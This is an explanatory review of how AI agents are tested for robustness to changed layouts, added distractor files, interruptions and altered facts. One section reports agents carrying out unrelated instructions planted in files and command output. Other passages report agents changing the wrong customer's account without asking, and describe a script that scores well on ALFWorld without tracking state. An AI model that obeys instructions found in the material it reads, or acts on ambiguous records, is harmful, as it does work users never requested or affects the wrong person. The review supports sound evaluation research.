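In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can still find a control after its page changes. They took 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of saved web pages with recorded human actions, and made three edited versions of each page: one at 70% zoom, one with a new visual theme and shuffled buttons, and one with text shrunk to 80% of its size, with a minimum of 11 pixels. A person checked that the target was still correct and unambiguous in every version.

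Each step had two instructions, a direct one that names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational one that describes it by its position relative to a neighbor ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). The three models have about seven billion parameters each and share a base, Qwen2.5-VL. UI-TARS-1.5 adds training on interfaces, and GTA1 adds reinforcement learning to UI-TARS-1.5. A click counted as correct if it fell inside the target's rectangle. The table gives accuracy on the original pages and the change in percentage points after each edit, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning.

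| Model and instruction | Original page (%) | 70% zoom | New style and button order | Smaller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1, direct | 92.8 | −3.6 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| GTA1, relational | 65.8 | −7.9 | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct | 86.9 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, relational | 45.0 | −4.9 | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, direct | 91.0 | −6.2 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, relational | 35.0 | −5.4 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

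Wang and colleagues tested each edit in 12 combinations of model, instruction type and reasoning mode. The zoom lowered accuracy significantly in nine of them, the new style in one and the smaller text in none. Rewording the instruction in relational terms lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 points, far more than any edit to the page did.

The average changes were small, but many individual outcomes changed. The new style changed the outcome of 698 of 4,680 clicks (14.9%), 378 from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. The zoom changed 726, 485 of them from right to wrong. The study didn't include a second run on the unedited pages, so we can't tell how many outcomes would have changed without any edit.

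Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized positions. They report that models clicked on whatever now occupied the target's old location, as this explanation predicts, but they don't say how often. The zoom also makes targets harder to hit. At 70%, a button covers 49% of its former area, so a click that is off by the same number of pixels is more likely to miss. To separate the two explanations, a tester could count how many wrong clicks land in the target's old rectangle and compare that with the number landing in other rectangles of the same size.

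### From single clicks to whole tasks

A small loss of accuracy per click can become a large loss over a task. If a task takes ten clicks and one mistake ruins it, UI-TARS-1.5's accuracy on direct instructions implies a success rate of 39% on the original pages (0.910¹⁰) and 19% at 70% zoom (0.849¹⁰). But an agent may notice a mistake and go back, or repeat the same mistake on every page, so click accuracy alone can't predict task success. UI-TARS-1.5 scores 89.7% and GTA1 92.4% on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard test of single clicks, but they complete about 27% and 45% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld, where a separate model does GTA1's planning.

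In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) tested agents on whole tasks. They built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a map, and 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. The goal check compares the complete state of the apps with the expected state. The appearance changes were a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a hard-to-read script font.

UI-TARS-1.5 did worse overall in the dark theme, perhaps because of the theme's lower contrast. Other agents did not show this overall drop. UI-TARS-1.5 removed a saved place from the map in 93% of runs with the default look, none with the dark theme, and all with the other two looks, but this isn't typical, because its success rate varied most on that task. GPT-4o forwarded a message in 7% of runs with the default look and 43% with the script font. These figures are consistent with one success in 14 runs and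 three in seven, so the difference may be due to chance.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) is a broader test. It rebuilds an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, most in the style of a different era of the web, while keeping the 231 goals and the underlying data the same. People completed 97.1% of tasks on every version. When the open model Qwen3-VL 8B was given screenshots with numbered boxes, it completed 2.6% on the oldest version and 21.4% on the version where it did best. When it was given the page's code, its completion rate ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%.

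Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents relying on images are more vulnerable to redesigns. The evidence from another model, Gemma-3 12B, is less clear, because its success rate varied by about seven points with either kind of input. The versions also differ in more than layout, since some older ones lack a table of contents and a newer shop has pop-up advertisements. These differences add steps to a task or remove help, so a lower score isn't always a violation of the simple relation.

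### Training on varied screens

If a model has learned fixed positions, training it on rearranged pages might help. Wang and colleagues tried this with UI-TARS-1.5 using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here equal to 0.042% of the model's parameters. The training sets contained either 6,500 or about 25,000 edited examples. Another set of 25,000 examples came from existing collections of real interfaces.

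None of these sets fixed the weakness. Before training, the zoom lowered the model's accuracy by 5.6 points on direct instructions and 5.4 on relational ones. After three passes through the 25,000 edited examples, it lowered accuracy by 5.9 and 5.8 points. Average accuracy on the original pages fell from 63.3% to 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this decline to the larger training set, but repeated passes through the data may have caused most of it. In their results, average accuracy was 63.1% after training on 6,500 examples and 62.9% after a single pass through 25,000. They also note that a small LoRA update is only one way to train and that other methods might work.

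Ishmam and Marino had more success with a different method. They trained the text model Qwen3 4B on a stronger agent's recorded runs, including its written plans and notes. After training on only the oldest version of the sites, the model completed 23.0% of tasks on that version but 9.7% on the fifth, down from 18.8% before training. Training on five versions raised its score on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%.

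The two results don't contradict each other. Ishmam and Marino updated the whole network and found that LoRA did significantly worse. Their model also read the accessibility tree, so its improvement doesn't show that training can fix errors in reading screenshots. Training on five versions also used more recordings than training on one, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

### Which of several items an agent picks

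Layout can also influence which item an agent chooses when several are reasonable. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to find the "BEST" item on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. They took the first item on each page as the target, applied one of 48 visual changes to it and recorded how often the agent clicked it in 50 trials.

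Moving the item to the end of the page had the clearest effect. OpenAI's computer-use agent clicked the item in 36.4% of trials when it was in its original place and in 0.8% when it was at the end. For UI-TARS, the rate fell from 25.6% to 11.1%. A colored background raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average, but the effect depended on the agent. One shade of purple raised the click rate to 44.5% for OpenAI's agent but lowered it from 28% to 6% for GLM-4.1V, an open model. Fonts and text colors had no consistent effect.

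Yu and colleagues also list the size of the item's box among the strong influences, although its overall effect was not statistically significant in their own tests. Enlarging the box by half raised Qwen3-VL's click rate from 32% to 68%. Shrinking it lowered Qwen3-VL's rate but raised UI-TARS's.

Because the request was for the "best" item, no choice was clearly wrong. The agents also saw only part of the page at a time and had to scroll. When the target was moved to last place, the share of trials in which OpenAI's agent mentioned it in its reasoning fell from 64.8% to 14.8%, so the agent may often have chosen an item before reaching the target.

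Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, removed the need to scroll. Their mock shop showed eight products in two rows of four, all in one screenshot, and a program shuffled the positions and varied the prices and ratings at random. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a product's appeal U, where

the probability of choosing product j = exp(Uⱼ) / the sum of exp(U) over all eight products.

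Being in the top row instead of the bottom row added 1.22 to U for Claude Sonnet 4, which multiplies a product's odds by about 3.4 (e^1.22). It added 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 favored the first column, while Claude favored the middle two. An earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favored the bottom row, so an update to the same model can reverse the bias.

The models still preferred certain positions when they received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so the preference doesn't come only from how they process images. Telling them to ignore position had little effect. Numbered boxes can create a similar bias, because moving a product on a labeled shelf usually changes its number too. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, separates the effect of a product's number from the effect of its position.

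The newest models that Allouah and colleagues tested made almost no errors when only one product fitted a stated budget, color or brand, even with shuffled positions. When nobody told the models what to value and the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7% of trials. Position therefore seems to matter most when the request leaves room for choice. Bob asked for the cheapest flight, so these results give little reason to expect that a new row order would change which flight a recent model books.

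### When order carries meaning

Shuffling a list can also take information away from an agent. Chi and colleagues randomized the list of page elements in easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images. GPT-4V's success rate fell from 74% to 44%, and Gemini 1.5's from 64% to 37%. Part of the drop probably comes from the choice of tasks, since the agent had already solved all of them with the list in its normal order. The shuffling also separated prices and descriptions from their products in the text, though the numbered screenshot still showed which belonged together.

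Visual edits can also change what a page means. A "Delete" button applies to the email next to it, so a tester who shuffles the buttons has to keep each one with its email. Gray often marks a button as unavailable, and a new color scheme can remove that signal. If a flight table has the heading "Lowest price first", an agent can reasonably take the top row, and a tester who reverses the rows without changing the heading makes the heading false.

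Requests can also refer to order. If Bob asks the agent to open the first result, reversing the results changes the right answer, so the relation is output-changing. If he names the result he wants, the order shouldn't matter. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) describes a phone user who wanted the delivery status of "the first order". A tester who rearranges the list of orders has to update the goal check or replace "first" with a description of the purchase. In *GUI-Perturbed*, the program writes its relational instructions after editing the page, so "the button above 'Email'" is still correct. The wording may then differ between the two versions of the page, which makes it harder to attribute a failure to the layout.

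An edit can also push a control out of view. Yu and colleagues' agents saw 1,200 pixels of the page at a time and moved 600 pixels with each scroll, so an item ending 3,000 pixels down needed three scrolls to be fully visible. The final state should still be the same, but the task now takes more steps and the agent has to realize that it should scroll. Chi and colleagues suspected in 2024 that agents almost never knew when to scroll. A tester can allow for this by raising the step limit and by running separate tests for moves within the visible area and moves below it. The tester can also check the run's record for whether the control ever appeared on screen, to separate agents that never found it from those that saw it and clicked elsewhere.

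## The case for varying the surrounding content

Two people with the same version of a travel app see the same buttons in the same places, but different trips, messages and saved searches. Researchers who favor varying this content argue that real environments differ mainly in this way. On this view, an agent that books Bob's flight from a nearly empty account may fail when the account holds six years of old trips. These researchers add files, records, browser tabs or notifications that the task doesn't need, or replace one user's data with another's.

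Benchmarks usually contain far less material than a workplace does. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured the effect of this difference in a simulated pharmaceutical company based on a real company's records. Two experts wrote eight tasks, such as auditing a change by a supplier, and each expert picked the files they thought each task needed, usually about nine. Agents then worked with either one expert's selection or everything the employee could see (775 files for half of the tasks). Three agents, built on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, together met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the small selections and 68.0% with all the files. With only eight tasks, the 95% interval for this difference is wide, from 1.0 to 15.6 points.

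The agents lost points mainly because they didn't find the evidence. They read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of criteria with the small selections and for 72.8% with all the files. When they read it, they met the criterion about equally often (82.7% and 84.2%), so the extra text seems to have done little harm in itself.

On one task, agents instead scored 13 points lower with the experts' selections, although they read the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect the experts left out records that help a reader understand the evidence. A tester who adds or removes "irrelevant" files can also misjudge which files matter.

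### What the added content must not change

Treat the environment state as a set of files and records, and let E be the distractors that the tester adds. The relation is then

C(φ(x)) = {S ∪ E : S ∈ C(x)}.

When the tester adds distractors to the environment, a correct final state is one that was correct without them, plus the unaltered distractors. If the tester compares only the part of the state that the request concerns, the relation is an invariance.

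The relation holds only while the agent can still reach the evidence it needs. If the flight search returns at most ten results and the tester adds fifty flights, the cheapest may drop off the list, and the agent can find it only if the tool offers a second page. The distractors must also not change which answers are correct. Finally, the agent's budget must still be large enough for the task. An agent that opens one file per step can check five files within a 30-step limit, but not fifty.

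Running a known solution in the edited environment is a quick check that the task is still possible. But a script with the right file's name written into it doesn't have to search for the file, so its step count is only a lower bound on the steps an agent needs. Hua and Lian set no limit on tool calls. They also had two reviewers look for the evidence among the files each employee could see, which exposed one real gap.

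A person usually has to check that the answer is still unique. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), which tests agents that moderate forums and manage shops, added related articles and orders to each task and filtered the machine-written ones by hand to make sure that none contained decisive evidence. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) also requires the goal check to reject the result of following the distractor. Otherwise an agent could use an expired supplier quote or a stale version of a table and still pass.

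### From a holiday photo to a second invoice

Suppose a folder holds one file, the March invoice from a printing company, with a total of 420. The user asks the agent to enter the total of the March printing invoice in an expenses sheet. The tester adds one of these files:

| Added file | Contents | Correct entry |
|---|---|---|
| beach.jpg | A holiday photo | 420 |
| minutes_march.docx | Notes from a March meeting | 420 |
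| invoice_april.pdf | The April printing invoice, total 380 | 420 |
| invoice_march_old.pdf | A March printing invoice, total 450, marked "Canceled" | 420 |
| invoice_march_2.pdf | A March printing invoice, total 450, with no such mark | None until the user says which invoice to use |

The distractors become harder to dismiss further down the table. An agent can rule out the photo by its name alone, but it has to open the canceled invoice to see that the invoice no longer applies. The relation no longer holds once the last file is added, because nothing in the folder shows which total the user wants.

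*Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company records, has tasks like the one with the canceled invoice. In one, two sales systems record different amounts for the same deal, and evidence elsewhere in the records shows which system the company relies on. Testers can grade added tools in the same way. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) uses 100 tools, with distractors that range from payment tools in an email task to near-duplicates such as "search_emails" and "search_email_ids".

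An agent can fail the invoice task in several ways. It can pick the wrong item, such as entering 380 from the April invoice. It can enter 420 but also do work nobody asked for, such as renaming every file. Or it can run out of steps while still opening invoices. A success rate alone can't distinguish these failures, but the tester can do so by listing the changes to the state and checking whether the trajectory ended at the step limit.

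### When a second match makes the request ambiguous

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, show how a near-duplicate can make a request ambiguous. In τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent can look up a customer by name and zip code, and the tool returns the first match. No two customers in the original database share both details. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks. In about two thirds of these, the request contains no other identifying detail.

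When the tool returned the added customer first, 13 agents changed the wrong account in 23.2% of conversations and completed only 10.2% of tasks, down from 64.7% with one customer. When the added customer came later in the database, the agents never changed the wrong account and completed 66.6% of tasks. The request and the added record were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from what the tool returned. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 tasks, also changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

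These failures can't all fairly be called agent errors, because the tool's output didn't show that a second customer existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup returns the same results whether one record matches or two, an agent will act without asking equally often in both cases. The test violates two of the conditions above, since the answer is no longer unique and the agent can't see why.

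A better lookup tool can restore the relation. In another version, the tool prompted for a street address when two customers matched, and the simulated user knew their own address. Agents then completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer.

If the tool reveals the second record, the tester can check whether the agent stops to ask which one the user means. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) recommends asking a specific question, such as whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success. Zhao and colleagues tested agents with requests such as canceling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. Older agents went ahead in 20% of runs when the search listed both reservations, and in 54% when it listed one and reported a total of two. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6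 Astra never went ahead in either case.

### One request on ten users' phones

A tester can replace a user's whole history instead of adding records one by one. In recordings from 83 people's phones, Park and colleagues found that six models did 4.9 points worse on screens with labels unique to one user. Those screens also involved different tasks and apps, so the team built PAIR, a program that sets up the same apps for different simulated users. It takes a user's interests from a written profile, ranks posts, songs, places and other items by how well they match, and fills the apps with the best matches. Most lists have 20 items in shuffled order.

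The test used ten users and 30 task templates, such as opening a saved note or replying to a chat, in ten apps. Each template had two kinds of target. A common target appeared in every user's app, so the request stayed the same while the items around it changed. A personal target came from the user's own content, so the request named a different item for each user. Only the common targets tested the relation exactly.

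Each template also had an explicit request, which quoted the target's label, and an implicit one, which described the target. This makes 120 task types, each with ten users. The table gives the percentage of all 1,200 tasks that each agent solved and the percentage of task types that it solved for every user. The last two columns give the percentage of subgoals, such as opening a menu or finding a post, that the agent completed once it reached them.

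| Agent | Tasks solved | Task types solved for all ten users | Subgoals on screens without user content | Subgoals on screens with user content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone 9B | 53.7 | 21.7 | 85.3 | 69.9 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 53.4 | 25.8 | 86.2 | 71.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 8B | 49.5 | 16.7 | 77.4 | 69.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 48.5 | 22.5 | 79.7 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 47.6 | 19.2 | 79.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 47.5 | 22.5 | 74.6 | 67.6 |

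If the agents had solved each task type for either every user or no user, the first two columns would match. If every attempt had been a coin toss, they would have solved about 0.1% of task types for all ten users. The results lie between these extremes, so agents solve some task types reliably and others only for certain users. The study has no repeated runs with the same user's data, so part of this inconsistency may be ordinary variation between runs.

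In the subgoal columns, all six agents did worse on screens with user content than on screens without it, by 7.0 to 15.4 percentage points. Personal content may not fully explain this gap, because screens without user content mostly require the agent to press a fixed control, while screens with user content often require it to find one item in a list. It is fairer to compare personal and common targets on screens with user content. All six agents completed a smaller share of subgoals for the personal targets, which fell 8.8 to 22.0 points below the screens without user content. PAIR chooses each user's items by the same interests, so a personal target probably has more near-duplicates around it. Over whole tasks, the agents solved 53.5% with common targets and 46.6% with personal ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

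Agents often failed by picking the wrong item, most often before the right one had appeared on screen. In one run, an agent opened a Reddit post with a similar title instead of scrolling further. In another, the agent chose the wrong video even though the right one was visible in the same list. Both requests gave the exact title. With implicit requests, some errors may not be the agent's fault, since Park and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic review can't guarantee that each description fits only one item. Agents were also limited to 20 or 30 actions, and reaching a target further down a list used up more of them.

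Park and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL 8B in two stages. Trajectory fine-tuning on explicit requests raised its success rate from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of task types it solved for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. In the second stage, a reinforcement-learning method called RePAIR compared the agent's runs for different users. It collects two runs of the same task type for each of two users and gives each run a reward of 1 or 0 for every subgoal on a screen with user content. Run j then receives the score

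Aⱼ = the average over those subgoals of (rⱼₖ − μₖ)/σₖ,

where rⱼₖ is the run's reward for subgoal k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward over the four runs. A subgoal with the same result in all four runs contributes zero. If both runs for one user reach the right post and both runs for the other user miss it, the successful runs score +1 on that subgoal and the others −1. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely.

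After RePAIR, the model solved 64.5% of tasks, and it solved 27.5% of task types for all ten users. Training with eight users instead of one raised the success rate by 8.6 points, which supports the idea that varied content helps. However, Park and colleagues chose the training task types partly because earlier agents had solved them for some test users and not others. The model never trained on the test users' data, but this choice focused its training on the tasks where it could improve most.

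### Extra work that nobody requested

Some distractors are instructions rather than items. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) started from the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They removed a necessary detail from each request and put it in a file or command output that the agent would probably read. Next to this cue they placed an unrelated instruction. In a database-recovery task, for example, the cue was that the log file was damaged and how many records to expect, and the distractor was an instruction to write the operating system's kernel version to a new file.

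An agent needs the cue to complete the task, so it can't do well by ignoring everything it reads. Mavali and colleagues multiply the share of tasks an agent completes after seeing the cue by the share of distractors it doesn't carry out, among those it sees. The first share counts only tasks the agent could solve with the original request. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the first and 27% on the second, for a product of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77% and 94%, for a product of 72%. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 88% of the distractors it saw. Newer models have since replaced all three.

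Agents that followed a distractor often also finished the requested task, so a goal check that tested only for the recovered records would pass them.

Agents carried out a distractor more often when it was more relevant to their task. Mavali and colleagues wrote three versions of each distractor. In a task about recovering lost changes to a personal website, all three asked for a list of installed software packages. The least specific version cited a general policy, the next mentioned the web application, and the most specific claimed that the list would help restore the missing edits. Across all tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 carried out 12% of the least specific versions, 32% of the middle ones and 50% of the most specific. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend.

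The same two models also followed the distractor 9 to 19 percentage points more often when it appeared beside the useful cue than when it appeared alone. Mavali and colleagues conclude that the cue makes the distractor more credible. But removing the cue also removed a detail that the task needed, which could change the agent's behavior in other ways. A cleaner control would supply that detail in the request.

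Location mattered less than one might expect. Agents followed 66% of the distractors they saw in command output, 53% in code comments and 73% in data files. The rate was only 11% in images, video and other binary files, perhaps because the models couldn't read the text. Each task had a single location, so variation between tasks may explain part of these differences.

Some of this extra work may not have been wrong. An employee who read that company policy required a list of packages might reasonably make one. Four of the researchers reviewed every distractor for relevance, and they revised 60 of the 89 tasks at least once, though more often because of the cue than the distractor. They also confirmed that carrying out the distractor didn't break the original solution.

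Filtering out instructions can make an agent fail its task. One defense cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini followed distractors from 65% to 3%, but the model's success rate fell from 36% to 1% because the filter also removed the cues.

### Crowded workspaces and time limits

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds files to workspaces that are already untidy. Its 200 tasks come from real sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform, and keep the old drafts and unrelated files that users had at the time. A program then adds backups, outdated versions, duplicated text, conflicting values and corrupted content. At the highest of three levels, it makes distractors from every file in the workspace, up to ten files per task.

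Five agent programs ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The score is out of 100. A checklist counts for 30% of it, and a model judge's rating of the finished documents counts for 70%.

| Agent program | Original workspace | Most added files | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 | 1.7 |
| Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 | 20.1 |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 62.9 | 18.5 |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 69.4 | 10.5 |
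| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 48.7 | 9.5 |

The model was the same throughout, so the differences come from the programs around it, which control how the agent searches, remembers and uses tools. OpenClaw lost the fewest points after DuMate, but it started with the lowest score, so its percentage loss was larger than OpenCode's (16% compared with 13%). DuMate is the developers' own product, and the tasks come from its users, so its small loss needs confirmation on other tasks.

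The added files may not always meet the conditions for a valid distractor. Niu and colleagues left the necessary input files unaltered, but a second file with conflicting values, like the second March invoice, can still make it unclear which one the user meant. Time is another concern, because each run was limited to 30 minutes and DuMate already averaged about 17 minutes per task in the original workspaces.

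Running out of time was common even without the extra files. Niu and colleagues examined 50 incomplete runs each for DuMate and Claude Code in the original workspaces, and traced 28% of DuMate's and 32% of Claude Code's to unfinished work or an exhausted budget. In one run, DuMate made all 20 requested slides, but spent its remaining time checking for overflowing text and never exported the slides. The study has no such breakdown for the crowded workspaces, so the lost points there could reflect wrong files, missed files or lack of time.

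### Interruptions during a task

Unlike an extra file, a notification arrives partway through a run and may block the screen. The edit φ then applies to the state at that moment instead of the initial state. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *D-GARA* with 152 tasks in eight Android apps. Their program triggered an interruption when certain words appeared on the screen, such as a battery warning, a lost connection, a permission request, an update prompt or a crash. Closing a dialog might return the agent to its task, but accepting a permission request might open the phone's settings.

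The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Agent | Solved without interruption | Solved both times | Lost after interruption | Solved only with interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 90 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 70 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 105 | 56 | 49 | 14 |
| AgentCPM-GUI 8B | 91 | 36 | 55 | 5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 72B | 77 | 37 | 40 | 23 |

An interruption is unlikely to make a task easier, so the gains in the last column roughly indicate how much the results vary by chance. For AgentCPM-GUI, losses outnumber gains by eleven to one, which is clear evidence of harm. GPT-4o lost 35 tasks and gained 22, a difference that chance could explain. Chen, Zhao and colleagues report the share of originally solved tasks that an agent still solves, which is 67% for GPT-4o. However, this measure counts every chance failure as a lack of robustness.

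Agents usually dealt with a dialog by closing it. When the only button was one such as "Install Now", Qwen2.5-VL solved 41% of the tasks it had solved before, compared with 96% when the dialog had two buttons. For AgentCPM-GUI, the figures were 9% and 82%. The single button makes the task longer, because the agent has to complete the installation and then return to the original task. It also forces a change that the user didn't request, so the goal check has to allow for the new software.

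Even after dealing with an interruption, an agent may act on its memory of the earlier screen. After one crash, GPT-4o reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the search term. It had entered the term before the crash, but the search box now held a suggestion from the app.

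## The case for changes that alter the right answer

When a tester renames Bob's booking tool, moves a button or adds fifty old trips to his account, the cheapest flight stays the same. An agent passes these tests if the edits don't affect its behavior. It may understand which details matter, or it may ignore the environment entirely. Some researchers argue that a tester can find out which is true only by changing the facts so that a different action is correct.

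### How a fixed routine passes

Suppose Bob's agent books AA-500 for every trip from London to Paris without looking at the prices. That booking is still correct when the tester reverses the rows, adds a third flight at 700 or cuts both prices by 100. The agent makes its first mistake when the tester swaps the two prices.

The same reasoning covers any agent that makes one fixed booking whatever the tester edits. Under an invariance relation, C(φ(x)) = C(x), so a booking that is correct in the source run is correct in every follow-up run. An output-changing edit catches the agent if C(x) and C(φ(x)) have no booking in common, because the agent's booking must then be wrong in at least one run. Lowering BA-200 to 300 isn't enough, because AA-500 stays correct.

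Renaming AA-500 to QX-713 would also expose this agent, but not one with a less crude routine. Suppose the cheapest flight in every test leaves in the afternoon, and an agent always books the afternoon flight. It passes after any renaming or reordering, much as the CoinRun policy succeeded on new levels until researchers moved the coin. The tester has to change the prices or the departure times to find out which the agent uses.

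*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) applies the argument to customer service. One agent asks about a complaint and works out a solution, another immediately offers a full refund, and both earn a "satisfied" rating. Cherep and colleagues suggest varying the complaint, since an agent that treats every complaint alike is probably following a script.

In a 2023 experiment with simulated walking robots, a simple program that moved the legs in a fixed rhythm, without using any sensors, was competitive with learned policies. Under sensor noise, the learned policies became much worse, while the fixed rhythm kept working. A robustness test therefore favors the program that uses no sensors. That may be the right result for steady walking, because ignoring a sensor is a fault only when its reading should change what the robot does.

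### Changing one fact

To test whether an agent uses a fact, the tester changes that fact, keeps everything else the same and works out the new correct answer. The tester also makes a control edit of similar size that does not change the correct answer. For Bob's task, each edit can add 300 to one price.

| Version | AA-500 | BA-200 | Correct booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 500 | AA-500 |
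| One-fact edit | 600 | 500 | BA-200 |
| Control edit | 300 | 800 | AA-500 |

An agent that always books AA-500 fails only after the one-fact edit. An agent that avoids any flight whose price has risen passes after both edits, so the tester needs further cases to catch it, such as raising AA-500's price to 400. If an agent switches flights as often after one edit as after the other, it is probably reacting to the disturbance or varying by chance.

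The goal check must reject the old answer as well as accept the new one. One test in *AGIBenchmark* gives agents outdated information and then explicitly corrects it, for example with a smaller budget for a weekend trip. Before running any agent, the benchmark's developers confirmed that a scripted solution based on the outdated information failed the goal check in every task.

The fact must also change everywhere the agent can find it. If an email in Bob's account still quotes AA-500 at 300, an agent that trusts the email has made a different mistake from one that never looked up the price. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports this problem with web agents, where altering the list of available actions left an agent's choice unchanged when the chosen element also appeared in its history. Even a test that moves only the clock, so that "tomorrow"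 means another day, must check for conflicting dates elsewhere in the environment.

Two runs of an agent can soon diverge, and their individual actions are then no longer comparable. A tester can either compare only the final states, or freeze a run at one point, change one fact, and compare the agent's next action with and without the change. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) took the second approach, using a small file system in which the agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive and leave locked ones alone. Each test used two copies of a saved prompt that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start.

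With written reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 18 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked and in 4 when it was locked. With reasoning on, the counts were 45 and 0. The model took into account whether the file was locked in both modes, but much more when it reasoned.

A harder version shows why the direction of the response matters. After the opening message, an event reversed the lock and announced the change without giving the new value, so the model had to combine the two messages. Without reasoning, it moved the file in 17 of 122 pairs when the file was now locked and in 4 when it was now unlocked. It was responding to the lock but using the outdated value, an error that a tester would have missed by counting every change in behavior as a sign of attention. With reasoning, the counts were 4 and 37.

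An agent can also respond sensibly without taking the expected action. In a related test, Qwen3.5-9B checked the file's status before doing anything else in 36 of 75 cases. Checking is a reasonable response to an unclear announcement, but it doesn't count as moving the file or leaving it alone because of the new value. A tester who examines only the next action needs to decide in advance which alternatives are acceptable.

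*MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the unedited version is necessary. Its agent retrieves notes from earlier tasks and decides whether to keep, adapt or reject each one. In 1,000 cases, a language model made minimal edits to the current state so that the retrieved note would no longer apply. In shopping tasks, the agent rejected 72.1% of the notes before the edits and 78.8% after, so the second figure alone would overstate the edits' effect. In household tasks, the rejection rate rose from 0.6% to 6.4%. Adapting a note may also have been acceptable in some cases, and the edits may not always have made the note useless.

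### Scoring both versions together

An agent that ignores the edit may still get half of the runs right, so averaging over the two versions can hide its failure. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving credit only when an agent handles both versions correctly. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task that the agent should complete and a copy with one change that makes it wrong to proceed. The change may be in the request, the environment or the tools. In one copy, for example, the approved version of a document is dated 2024 in the document's own record but 2025 in the official registry.

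Each pair has one version where the agent should act and one where it should stop, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Newer models have since replaced both. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those where they should stop. They did worst on pairs with conflicting evidence, getting an average of 28% right.

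Failing such a pair doesn't prove that the agent overlooked the changed fact. In the tasks where agents could discover the problem only by using tools, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had returned the relevant information. The scoring was also strict, since an agent had to refuse openly or ask a question. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent avoided the critical action without saying that it was refusing.

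### A script that solves ALFWorld

In November 2026, Chen and Chen published LOOKOUT, a set of tests to identify which information an agent uses. They applied it to ALFWorld's household text games. Trained agents complete about 90% of these games, and researchers often take this as evidence that the agents act on what they observe. For instance, to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, an agent seemingly has to look for the bowl, notice it and keep track of what each action achieves.

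Chen and Chen wrote a script, Patrol, that does much less. It counts how often each kind of object appeared in each kind of place in the training games, then searches those kinds of places in order of frequency. At each stop it opens whatever is closed and checks only whether the target is there. Once it finds the target, it runs a fixed sequence of actions for that type of task. In one game it searched cabinets 6, 5 and 4, found a bowl in cabinet 4, and finished the task in ten steps.

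Patrol solved all 134 test games with unfamiliar room layouts, in an average of 9.7 steps. The benchmark's hand-coded expert solved 90.3% of them. Patrol also solved 138 of 140 games with familiar layouts. A high score on ALFWorld therefore doesn't show that an agent tracks the effects of its actions, though trained agents may work differently from Patrol.

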